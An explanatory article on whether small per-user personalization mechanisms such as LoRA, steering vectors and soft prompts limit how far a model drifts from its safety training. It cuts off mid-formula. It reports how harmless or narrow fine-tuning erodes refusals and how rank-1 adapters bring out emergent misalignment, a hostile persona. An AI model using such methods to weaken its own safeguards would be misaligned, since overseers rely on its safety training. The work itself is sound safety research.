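# Small personalization mechanisms as a way to limit how far a language model can move

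## What a personalization mechanism changes, and what capacity means

Personalizing a language model means fitting its answers to one user's tone, habits, history or opinions. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalized model as one that computes its answer from the query plus data about the user, so two people who type the same question can get different replies. The personalization mechanism is the part of the system that holds what is specific to one user and changes the answers accordingly. It may be a complete retrained copy of the model or a single sentence of text. The base model is the safety-trained model before anyone has fitted it to a user.

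A user who prefers short, blunt answers asks a language model whether cooked rice keeps in the freezer. The base model writes a friendly paragraph with a storage tip and an offer of further help, but she would rather have "Yes, a month or so." A developer has about eight common ways to make the model answer like that, and they differ greatly in size.

Researchers developed the smaller trained mechanisms mainly to save money. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) worked with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters whose weights take up 350 gigabytes. A hundred retrained copies would take up 35 terabytes. With their method, each extra copy took up about 35 megabytes, so a hundred copies and the original model fit in about 354 gigabytes. People have also come to see these mechanisms as safe, reasoning that a mechanism that changes less can do less damage. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*,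 Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) write that people often treat such tuning as "a cheap and safe way to customize AI models", but they dispute that it is safe.

### Where each mechanism acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. These intermediate vectors are called activations, and they vary with the input. The layers compute them using matrices of numbers called weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. After the final layer, the model turns the last activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

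Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value from each activation, compares the current query with the keys of earlier positions, and mixes in the earlier values according to how well their keys match the query. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It expands the vector, transforms it, and returns it to its original width through a matrix called the down projection.

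Safety training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. According to Taraghi and colleagues, Meta filtered unsafe material out of Llama 3's training text before tuning the model, first on answers to imitate and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The tuning was meant to make the model refuse unsafe requests without also refusing borderline ones. Its tendency to refuse is spread through its ordinary computation, with no separate module that a developer could isolate, so anything that alters the computation can in principle alter the refusals.

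In full fine-tuning, the developer collects short, blunt answers that the user liked and nudges all the model's weights until such answers become more probable.

LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, freezes the model's weights, so training doesn't change them, and learns a small correction. For an input x, the corrected layer computes W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the frozen weight matrix and A and B are thin matrices learned in training. The dimension that A and B share is called the rank. At rank 4, A reduces the input to four numbers, and B turns them into a vector that is added to the layer's original output. B starts at zero, so training begins from an exact copy of the base model.

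A third option, IA3, rescales a model's activations instead of adding to its weights as LoRA does. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, trained vectors that multiply the keys, the values and the inner feed-forward activations entry by entry. An entry of 1 leaves its component unchanged, and an entry of 0 sets it to zero.

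A steering vector is even simpler. The developer picks a layer and adds one fixed vector to its activations while the model writes. For the blunt user, the vector might be the average activation over curt answers minus the average over chatty ones.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained key and value vectors that sit before the real text in every layer, where every later position can attend to them. The vectors act like those of earlier words but don't correspond to any actual words. The paper also discusses personalization as a possible use, in which each user gets a prefix trained only on that user's data, and the operator adds or removes users by adding or deleting prefixes.

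A soft prompt adds its trained vectors, called "virtual tokens", only at the model's input, where word vectors normally enter, and the frozen layers compute everything after that. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024) contrasts this method, prompt-tuning, with prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors to the keys and values of every layer.

The last two mechanisms are plain text. A profile is a fixed description of the user, such as "This user prefers short, blunt answers," in the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. With retrieved memory, the system stores notes from earlier sessions and selects a few for each query, so it may include a note about bluntness when the user asks about rice but not when she asks about her taxes.

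Fine-tuning, LoRA and steering can all be described as changes to the same operation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a layer's basic operation as Wx + b, where b is a constant vector called the bias. An intervention can change W by ΔW and b by Δb, which changes the output by ΔW·x + Δb. Fine-tuning a layer can use both terms, LoRA uses a ΔW made from two thin matrices, and steering uses only Δb.

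A steering vector adds the same thing whatever the input, whether the model is answering a question about rice or one about explosives, though later layers may react differently in the two cases. LoRA's addition depends on x, so training can make it large on one kind of input and close to zero on another. But at rank 4, all of LoRA's additions to a matrix's output lie in a four-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions.

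### How many numbers each one stores

The table's counts assume a model with 32 layers, activations 4,096 numbers wide, a feed-forward width of 11,008, and keys and values as wide as the activations. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters in a LoRA correction to one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. The other counts follow from the descriptions above. The IA3 count uses Taraghi and colleagues' placement, on the query, value and down projections. Scaling keys instead of queries, as in the original method, gives the same total for this model.

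| Mechanism | Acts on | Calculation | Trained numbers per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile or retrieved memory | input text | none | 0 |
| Steering vector at one layer | activations | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Soft prompt of 20 tokens | input vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| IA3 | activations, by scaling | 32 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 11,008) | 614,400 |
| LoRA of rank 4 on query and value matrices | weights | 32 × 2 × 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 2,097,152 |
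| Prefix of 20 positions | attention | 32 × 20 × 2 × 4,096 | 5,242,880 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | every weight | about 7 billion |

Whether a mechanism works like a prompt or changes the model's weights doesn't determine how large it is. The prefix, which works like a prompt, is two and a half times as large as the LoRA, which changes the weights. With only eight positions, the prefix would be exactly as large as this rank-4 LoRA. The order also depends on the architecture. Many newer models use narrower keys and values. If those were 1,024 numbers wide, the original prefix would shrink to 1,310,720 numbers and the LoRA to 1,703,936, making the LoRA larger.

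The profile stores no trained numbers at all. If size in this sense measured what a mechanism can do, a profile could do nothing.

### Four things "bounded" can mean

People who call a small mechanism bounded may mean that it has few parameters, that it can produce few behaviours, that it makes only a small change to the model's activations or outputs, or that a person can read and remove the change. These are separate claims, and the mechanisms rank differently on each.

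A small parameter count is the easiest limit to check and the least informative. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2 to the power of 65,536 settings, which is far too high a ceiling to rule anything out. Below that ceiling, parameter count is only loosely related to ability. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained soft prompts of different lengths for the T5 family of models and scored them on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Most sizes of T5 needed more than one virtual token to do well, but the largest, with 11 billion parameters, did well with one. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that 5 tokens and 150 tokens gave the same score at that size, despite a thirtyfold difference in parameters. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger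 model needs less of a signal to reach a target behaviour. If so, most of the ability is in the frozen model, and the soft prompt selects from it.

A mechanism's capacity is the number of behaviours it can produce, and the number of trained parameters is only a rough measure of it. That measure fails for text prompts, which have no trained parameters but can still produce many different outputs. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studies this using the reachable set, an idea from control theory, which here means all the outputs a model can be made to give by adding some prompt to a fixed text. The experiments searched for prompts of at most 10 tokens that, when added to a passage from Wikipedia, made a chosen token the model's most likely next one. Such a prompt existed more than 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens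 the model had ranked most likely. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the most likely with prompts of 4 tokens or fewer.

Those prompts were optimized to produce one next token, and nobody's honest profile looks like that. A sentence about liking short answers will not by itself move the model through the reachable set. But the result does show that a mechanism with no trained parameters can still have capacity. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 different ten-token texts, and although most of them surely have much the same effect, the frozen model will respond to whichever one it receives. The limits on a profile come from who writes it and what they put in it.

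Li and Liang rank ordinary text as the least expressive of the prompt-like methods, followed by free vectors at the input (a soft prompt) and then a full prefix. A soft prompt can do anything a text prompt of the same length can do, because its vectors can match those of any real words. They can also take values that belong to no word.

A change is small if it moves the model a short distance, however many parameters it has. A steering vector multiplied by ten still has 4,096 numbers, but it moves the activations ten times as far. *Why Steering Works* includes such a multiplier in its formula for weight changes too, so the same holds for LoRA. The distance the activations move also doesn't determine how much the outputs change. A large move in one direction may have little effect on the outputs, while a small move in another may change them a lot (a single direction can control whether the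 model refuses a request).

The fourth claim, that one can read the change and remove it, combines two claims. Most of the mechanisms are easy to remove. The operator deletes the profile, the prefix or the steering vector, and with LoRA, as Hu and colleagues point out, can undo even a correction already merged into the weights by subtracting BA. Full fine-tuning is the exception, because the operator can go back only by having kept the original model. Removal restores the base model for the next answer but does not change the answers already given. Reading the change is harder than removing it. Anyone can read a profile, but Lester and colleagues could not interpret the real words closest to their trained virtual tokens, apart from the category labels they had used as starting values. Being able to read a text also doesn't mean knowing its effect, as the odd prompts in *What's the Magic Word?*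 show.

### Measuring drift

Drift is how far the personalized model's answers differ from the base model's on the same inputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the personalized model gives to an output x, and Q(x) is the base model's probability for the same output, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the personalized model favours outputs that the base model considered unlikely.

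Suppose a harmful request has two possible outcomes, refusal and a harmful answer. The base model refuses with probability 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the personalized model refuses with probability 0.90. The divergence is 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01), or about 0.14. (Swapping P and Q gives about 0.07, so the direction matters.) For the question about rice, suppose the base model gives a short answer with probability 0.10 and the personalized model with probability 0.90. That divergence is about 1.76.

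So a tenfold increase in the chance of a harmful answer produces one twelfth as much KL divergence as a harmless change of manner. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, regardless of whether the change was bad.

### The assumption in two steps

Safety erosion is a rise in harmful answers after personalization, compared with the base model. Experimenters usually measure it with the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Many papers call this the attack success rate. The belief that small mechanisms are safer depends on two steps, both of which must hold. The capacity step is that low capacity limits drift, and the drift step is that limited drift limits safety erosion.

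The capacity step has some merit, because frozen weights keep what earlier training put there and a small mechanism has less room to overwrite it. Li and Liang found a hint of this in work unrelated to safety. When they trained on news articles and tested on sports articles, the prefix-tuned model's summaries scored slightly better than the fully fine-tuned model's (31.5 against 30.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary). They thought that preserving the original parameters might explain the difference, but left the reason open.

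The best argument against inferring that a small mechanism can't move a model far comes from the same literature, whose main claim is that small mechanisms match full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. At 11 billion parameters, the soft prompts of Lester and colleagues matched full tuning with less than one twenty-thousandth of the task-specific parameters. A mechanism that does a new task as well as a retrained model must have moved the outputs on that task a long way.

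A mechanism's small capacity does not logically limit how far it can move a model. For example, a system could store one bit per user and use it to select either the base model or a copy without safety training. The system has only two possible behaviours, but they can be arbitrarily far apart. The claim that low capacity limits drift is therefore an empirical one about the mechanisms people actually use and the data they train them on. An experiment would refute it by holding the base model and the user's data fixed and finding that a lower-capacity mechanism moves the model as far as a higher-capacity one, or farther.

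Whether the drift step holds depends on where drift is measured. If drift is small on the harmful requests themselves, the step follows from Pinsker's inequality. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 on a harmful request can raise the chance of a harmful answer by at most 10 percentage points. But someone who tunes a model for blunt answers will naturally measure drift on ordinary requests, or average it over everything users send. If that average is 0.02 and one request in a thousand is harmful, the divergence on the harmful ones could be as high as 20, where the inequality guarantees nothing.

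The version worth testing is therefore the one about ordinary requests. A personalized model that barely differs from the base model on everyday questions but answers clearly more of the harmful ones would refute it. Large drift without erosion would not refute it, because the step implies safety only when drift is small. The blunt user's model may change nearly every answer and still refuse everything it refused before, since a refusal can also be short and blunt.

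Distinguishing the two steps requires measuring capacity, drift and harmful answers. Taraghi and colleagues compared four small mechanisms and scored the resulting models on safety, fairness and conversational quality. This design can detect whether a small mechanism makes a model less safe, but identifying which step failed would also require measuring how far each model had drifted on ordinary requests.

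## Fine-tuning weights for each user, from all weights to thirteen numbers

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it allows the largest changes to the model and is the natural baseline for smaller mechanisms. It also requires a complete copy of the model for every user, so the practical version is to train one LoRA per user.

### One LoRA per user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built OPPU, an early system of this kind. The name is short for "One PEFT Per User", and PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) covers all methods that train few parameters. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict what a particular person would choose or write. In one task the model tags films as the user would, and in another it paraphrases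 a tweet in the user's style.

Tan and colleagues first trained the model to tag films, using data only from people outside the group of 100 test users, and merged what it learned into the weights. They then froze the model and trained a separate LoRA on each test user's history, so only the thin matrices A and B differ between users. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the weight matrix they modify. Tan and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in all 32 layers, for a total of about 4.2 million numbers per user, or 8 megabytes.

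The training signal depends on the user's history. If the history pairs film descriptions with the tags the user chose, training makes those tags more probable. If the history is only text, such as old tweets, the LoRA learns to predict each next token. To answer a query, the system loads the user's LoRA on top of the shared model. It can also add a written profile or retrieved pieces of the history to the prompt.

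The LoRA, with 4.2 million trained numbers, did not reliably personalize the model better than a paragraph of text. On film tagging, the LoRA alone raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. Retrieving four items from the user's history, with no LoRA, reached 62.2%. When the task was to guess which of two papers a researcher would cite, the LoRA raised accuracy only from 65.9% to 68.3%, while a text profile reached 75.6%. Combining the LoRA, the profile and one retrieved item gave the best result on both tasks.

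Among the trained mechanisms, size did matter. LoRA generally personalized best, then IA3, then a soft prompt, and Tan and colleagues attribute this order to the number of trained parameters. (They give LoRA's share of the model's parameters as 0.01% and IA3's as 0.06%. A rank-8 LoRA on these matrices is about 0.06% of the model, so the two figures appear to be swapped, and the explanation works only once they are switched back.)

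Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment that matters for safety, although they designed it for another purpose. They limited each user's history to the 100 items least related to the query. On the citation task, retrieval did worse than no personalization (62.6% against 65.9%), but the LoRA trained on the same unrelated items still scored 68.3%. A LoRA is active on every query, including those unlike anything in the user's history, and a harmful request will often be one of these. They scored only how well the models matched their users, so the OPPU results don't show how personalization affected refusals.

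### What harmless preferences can cost

The closest measurement of that cost comes from reward models. A reward model reads a request and an answer and returns a score for the answer, and developers use such scores to train chat models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained a separate reward model for each user from pairs of answers of which the user had preferred one. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to request x, the model's probability that the user prefers y₁ to y₂ is

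P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for the choices the user actually made.

Dong and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning. They tested it before and after with RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. In the safety part, the better answer is usually a refusal of a harmful request. Before fine-tuning, the model got 92% of the safety pairs and 84% of the reasoning pairs right.

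Dong and colleagues used three sets of users. The users in P-SOUPS are synthetic and differ in the expertise, informativeness and style they want. In Personal-LLM, the users are eight existing reward models. In TL;DR, they are five human annotators who chose between summaries of Reddit posts. For comparison, Dong and colleagues also trained one model on everybody's pooled choices.

| Training data | Users' own choices predicted, before → after | Safety (92% before) | Reasoning (84% before) |
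|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 51% → 66% | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, one model for all | 51% → 49% | 70% | 58% |
| Personal-LLM, one model per user | 62% → 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM, one model for all | 62% → 73% | 83% | 75% |
| TL;DR, one model per user | 65% → 65% | 93% | 84% |
| TL;DR, one model for all | 65% → 63% | 87% | 83% |

The individual models lost 10 points of safety accuracy on P-SOUPS, 4 on Personal-LLM, and none on TL;DR. Reasoning fell by 7 points on P-SOUPS and 1 on Personal-LLM. The P-SOUPS result is the most troubling because those preferences are about how the model answers. A user can prefer short, blunt answers without wanting the model to accept harmful ones.

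The pooled models lost more safety than the individual ones on all three datasets, so the loss that Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax" seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data, whether or not the result is personal. The size of the loss also doesn't match how much a model learned about its users, since the pooled P-SOUPS model learned nothing useful about their choices and lost the most. Users disagree on nearly every pair in P-SOUPS, so the pooled data trains the model in opposite directions, which may do additional damage.

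These are reward models, which score answers rather than write them. Training a user's chat model against a weakened reward model might pass the weakness on, but the experiment didn't test this. It also used only LoRA, so it shows that LoRA can weaken safety judgments, but not whether full fine-tuning would have weakened them more.

For chat models, the warning about harmless data goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites it and two similar papers for the finding that fine-tuning on even a small amount of harmless data, including with LoRA, can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

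In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) examine what such training does inside a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 6,000 ordinary coding requests. They trained one version on secure code and another on code with security holes, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning for each. They also subtracted the average activations of the raw model from those of its instruction-tuned version, which gives a direction from "raw" to "tuned".

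All four fine-tuned versions of the instruction-tuned model moved mostly back along that direction. The cosine of their movement with the direction was between −0.75 and −0.80, where −1 would be exactly backwards. The movement was similar whether the models were trained on secure or insecure code, and whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' warning, but it is evidence about activations and doesn't show how many harmful requests the models would answer. The direction also covers everything else that instruction tuning changed, including tone and format. Drake and Eberstadt trained on plain text without the usual chat formatting, which may account for part of the movement.

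### Thirteen numbers

An ordinary LoRA has a minimum size because the number of values it trains depends on the widths of the matrices as well as on the rank. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes at least 3 million numbers. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, can be smaller because it reuses directions already in the weights instead of training new ones.

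It relies on the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength, and ranks them from strongest to weakest. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pairs and freezes them. The changed matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_kP_k)Vᵀ

The factors apply from right to left. Vᵀ measures the input along the two strongest input directions, which gives two numbers. The fixed, random two-by-two matrices P₁ to P_k mix those numbers, Σ scales the result by the original strengths, and U turns it into a full-length output. Training can change only the multipliers v₁ to v_k.

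With k = 1, each matrix needs one number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, so it would need 196 numbers. Morris and colleagues reduced this by using the same number for a group of matrices. With about fifteen matrices per group, 13 numbers are left, which take up 26 bytes.

Those 26 bytes still change billions of weights, because each number scales a correction to every entry of some fifteen large matrices.

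Morris and colleagues trained the 13 numbers by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made those with the right final answer more probable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, but their results table lists the same model at 88.2% before training and 91.8% after. The gain is therefore either 15 points or less than 4.

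The average over six maths tests is a better guide. It rose from 40.3% before fine-tuning to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 53.2% with 196, while fine-tuning all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. The exact fraction is not very reliable because Morris and colleagues took the 40.3% and 55.2% scores from another group's paper, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

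Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size. It raised the score from 76% to 83% with 13 numbers and to 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. To match a score reached by reinforcement learning, supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger.

Morris and colleagues explain this by what each method requires the parameters to store. A written solution contains the reasoning that matters and a lot of wording that doesn't, and supervised training fits the model to every token without distinguishing the two. In reinforcement learning, the only information about quality is whether each attempt was right, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. Differences between attempts that don't affect correctness tend to cancel out over many samples, and the little that remains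 fits in a tiny update. Morris and colleagues support this hypothesis with the difference in scores but do not test it separately.

Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their fully trained score, and the smallest updates helped only the larger models. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems.

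All this fits their theory that the model already has the knowledge needed for the problems and only its style has to change, for instance towards longer solutions. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) had reached much the same idea with ordinary LoRA. They spent about nine dollars on computing to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a 30-problem maths competition from 23.3% to 43.3%. They suggest that LoRA quickly adapted the format of the reasoning and left the model's knowledge mostly unchanged.

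If that is right, a tiny mechanism's size limits what it can add to the model. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, too few to store a user's address book or writing history. But choosing between two things the model can already do takes only one bit. A model that has the knowledge to answer a harmful request but has been trained to refuse doesn't need to learn anything new to answer it.

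That last step goes beyond the experiment, which covered only mathematics. The experiment also doesn't show that 13 numbers could personalize a model. A user's history is mostly text to imitate, as in OPPU, and TinyLoRA did badly when trained to imitate text. The user's ratings could serve as a reward, but they are noisier than a check on whether a math answer is right.

### Broad misbehaviour from a rank-one adapter

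Work on emergent misalignment provides more direct evidence that a small change can bring out unwanted behaviour. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, fine-tuned models on code with undisclosed security holes and then asked them questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers were hostile or dangerous. Drake and Eberstadt, citing these results, give the rate as about 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open Qwen model that specializes in code.

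In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a model give bad answers far outside the subject of its training data. They froze the model's weights and found that training a single rank-1 LoRA on narrow sets of bad advice, for example on medicine or money, was enough. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such a LoRA has 8,192 numbers, about a millionth of the number in a 7-billion-parameter model.

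In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They asked eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had another language model score the answers for alignment and coherence. Misaligned answers appeared both with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

But the effect was fragile. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model permanently, and further bad advice had no effect. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, though, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites work from 2026 in which the measured rate changed substantially when the same answers were scored with different judges or thresholds.

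Rao and colleagues also tested the adapted models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The models gave bad answers to innocent questions, while their handling of harmful ones stayed about the same. Anyone who checks a personalized model only by its harmful-answer rate could therefore miss this failure.

Drake and Eberstadt varied the LoRA rank while keeping the model and the insecure code the same. Their LoRAs covered every layer, so even the rank-1 version had millions of trainable numbers.

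| Mechanism on Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% |

The smallest LoRA did the most harm, though the individual rates are uncertain, since rank 32 gave 3.4% in another of the researchers' experiments. The researchers suggest that a low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. On this account, training instead strengthens a "persona" the model already has, which would both write insecure code and give bad advice, because this fits the data with less capacity. With a higher rank, the model can learn the coding habit without strengthening that persona.

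Several of their results support this account. They found a direction in the activations that separates misaligned from aligned answers, and could already detect it in the raw model, before instruction tuning. When they added one model's direction to the activations of another that shared only its original training, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions. The effect is small, but it required no training. Results from inoculation, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour, also support the account. The prompts then explain the behaviour, so training should change the model's general character less. With inoculation, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero.

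Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the training brings out something already in the model.

Blocking the persona direction doesn't always reduce misalignment, though. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on openly bad medical advice and steered it away from that direction during training, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

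In personalization, the risk depends on what is in the user's history. Their models trained on secure code or good medical advice showed little or none of this failure, so ordinary harmless histories may well be safe. But a per-user LoRA learns to imitate whatever its user wrote, and some users write bad medical advice, which could cause the failure.

### Does forgetting less make LoRA safer?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) offers a good defense of LoRA. It tested models trained on code and mathematics, and according to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, LoRA at low ranks gained less of the new skill than full fine-tuning but kept more of what the model could do before. If refusing harmful requests is something a model can forget, a small LoRA should preserve it better than full fine-tuning.

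The Qwen experiments partly test the capacity step, the claim that a smaller mechanism moves the model less, because Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far each model's activations moved on a fixed set of inputs. The activations moved about 88 units in total with the rank-1 LoRA and 154 with full fine-tuning. Both moved back towards the raw model at about the same angle, so LoRA also moved less far in that direction. The capacity step therefore held for activations.

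The drift step failed because the rank-1 LoRA moved the activations a little over half as far as full fine-tuning but produced about thirty times as many misaligned answers. The LoRA's movement pointed partly along the persona direction (a cosine of 0.17), while full fine-tuning's pointed slightly away from it (−0.10). Choosing the mechanism by least total movement would therefore have led a developer to the one that produced more misaligned answers. Activation movement is only a stand-in for drift in the answers, and the misaligned answers were to innocent questions, so the result doesn't show that a model also loses its refusals faster with LoRA.

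The ordering also doesn't show that training fewer weights is worse in general. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model, at most about 2% of answers were misaligned at any rank, with no peak at rank 1. The choice of training data made more difference than the choice between rank 1 and all the weights. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, whose harm is plain in the text, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, twice the rate of the worst LoRA trained on insecure code.

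## What soft prompts and prefixes can and cannot make a model do

The trained vectors of a soft prompt or prefix can affect the answer only through the model's frozen attention, so a user's data can teach the model less this way than through LoRA. This restricts harmful answers only if the model would have to learn something new to give them.

### How a user gets a soft prompt

The simplest method trains a separate soft prompt on each user's history, as Tan and colleagues did in one version of OPPU. Other systems train one shared network that turns each user's history into a soft prompt.

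*User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting* (Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) describes UEM, an early system of this type built at Google. Its task was to name the film genres a person likes, given the films they had watched and rated. A text encoder converts each film's details into vectors, and a small transformer with 65 million parameters turns those into one virtual token per film. A hundred films therefore take up a hundred positions, while fifty films written out as text take up nearly 16,000.

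With 100 films, the larger version of UEM reached an F1 score of 0.44 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A model that read 5 films as text scored 0.26. A model designed for long inputs read 50 films as text and scored 0.56, but it needed much more computing. Doddapaneni and colleagues trained the language model along with the shared network, so their results don't show what the virtual tokens could do alone.

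In *PERSOMA*, Hebert, Sayana and colleagues (2024) tested that on the same task with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. With fifty films, their best network scored 0.57 when they also trained the language model and 0.54 when they froze it. Counting the genres the user had watched most and least scored 0.17. Nearly all the improvement was therefore possible without training the language model.

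Each system stores the user's history, or the encoder's vectors for it, and the shared network computes the soft prompt from that. Neither trains any parameters for a particular user.

In *Latent Personal Memory*, or LPM, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) give each user some trained numbers as well. In their main experiment, a user has eight sets of 32 memory slots, and each slot holds 256 numbers, which makes 65,536 in total. When the user asks something, a small frozen encoder turns the question into a vector e(x). For each set of slots M, the shared network then computes

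softmax( W_Q e(x) · (W_K M)ᵀ / √d ) · W_V M

This is ordinary attention, with the question as the query and the slots as the text. The network finds the slots that best match the question, mixes their contents, and converts the mixture into one virtual token. Eight virtual tokens then go in front of the question. The same slots produce different soft prompts for different questions, such as one about rice and one about taxes.

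To train the slots, Das and colleagues cut a user's history into chunks. The system makes a soft prompt from one chunk, and training adjusts the slots so that the frozen model gives the next chunk a higher probability. They tested the result with Qwen3-8B as the language model on PersonaMem, which has 20 users with histories of about 32,000 tokens and 589 multiple-choice questions about them.

| Method | Accuracy | Reported trained numbers, 20 users | Per user |
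|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 53.3% | 0 | 0 |
| LPM | 48.2% | 1.3 million | 65,536 |
| Retrieved pieces of the history | 44.5% | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA for each user | 44.3% | 154 million | about 7.7 million |
| Soft prompt for each user (450 tokens) | 31.2% | 40 million | about 2 million |

Das and colleagues report gains of 8.8% over LoRA and 54.4% over prompt tuning. These are relative gains, equal to about 4 and 17 percentage points.

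The count of 1.3 million is exactly 20 times 65,536, so it leaves out the shared network. That network must be considerably larger than all the slots together. By the formula above, each of the eight sets needs its own matrix of about a million numbers to turn a mixture of 256-number slots into a virtual token 4,096 numbers wide. LPM stores over a hundred times less per user than LoRA, but its per-user size shows only how much can differ between users. The effect of those differences on the model also depends on the shared network, as in other systems built from shared components.

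LPM was much better at tracking preferences than at remembering facts. It answered 36% of the questions about facts the user had mentioned, while retrieval answered 53%. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, LPM and LoRA both scored about 33% and ordinary prompt tuning scored 32%, while a model given the whole conversation scored 71%.

The main experiments in all three papers measure how well a model predicts its users' tastes or recalls what they said, and none includes harmful requests. Das and colleagues also checked for side effects and found that, with LPM, the model's score fell from 92.3% to 90.8% on school maths and rose from 68.5% to 70.3% on a general knowledge test. But a model could keep both abilities and still refuse harmful requests less often. LPM also needs its own test on harmful requests, because they produce soft prompts that ordinary questions never produce.

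### What one added vector does to attention

Suppose a model is answering the question about rice and attends to two earlier tokens, "rice" and "freezer". Their keys score 2 and 1 against the current query. Attention raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "rice" gets e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73 of the attention, and "freezer" gets 0.27. The ratio between them is e, about 2.7 to 1.

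Now a developer adds one prefix vector, whose key scores 3 with the same query. The total becomes 20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7 = 30.2. The prefix takes about 0.67 of the attention, while "rice" drops to 0.24 and "freezer" to 0.09. "Rice" still gets 2.7 times as much attention as "freezer", because the prefix changes only the total, and attention divides both words' values by that same total.

If a is the prefix's share of the attention, then

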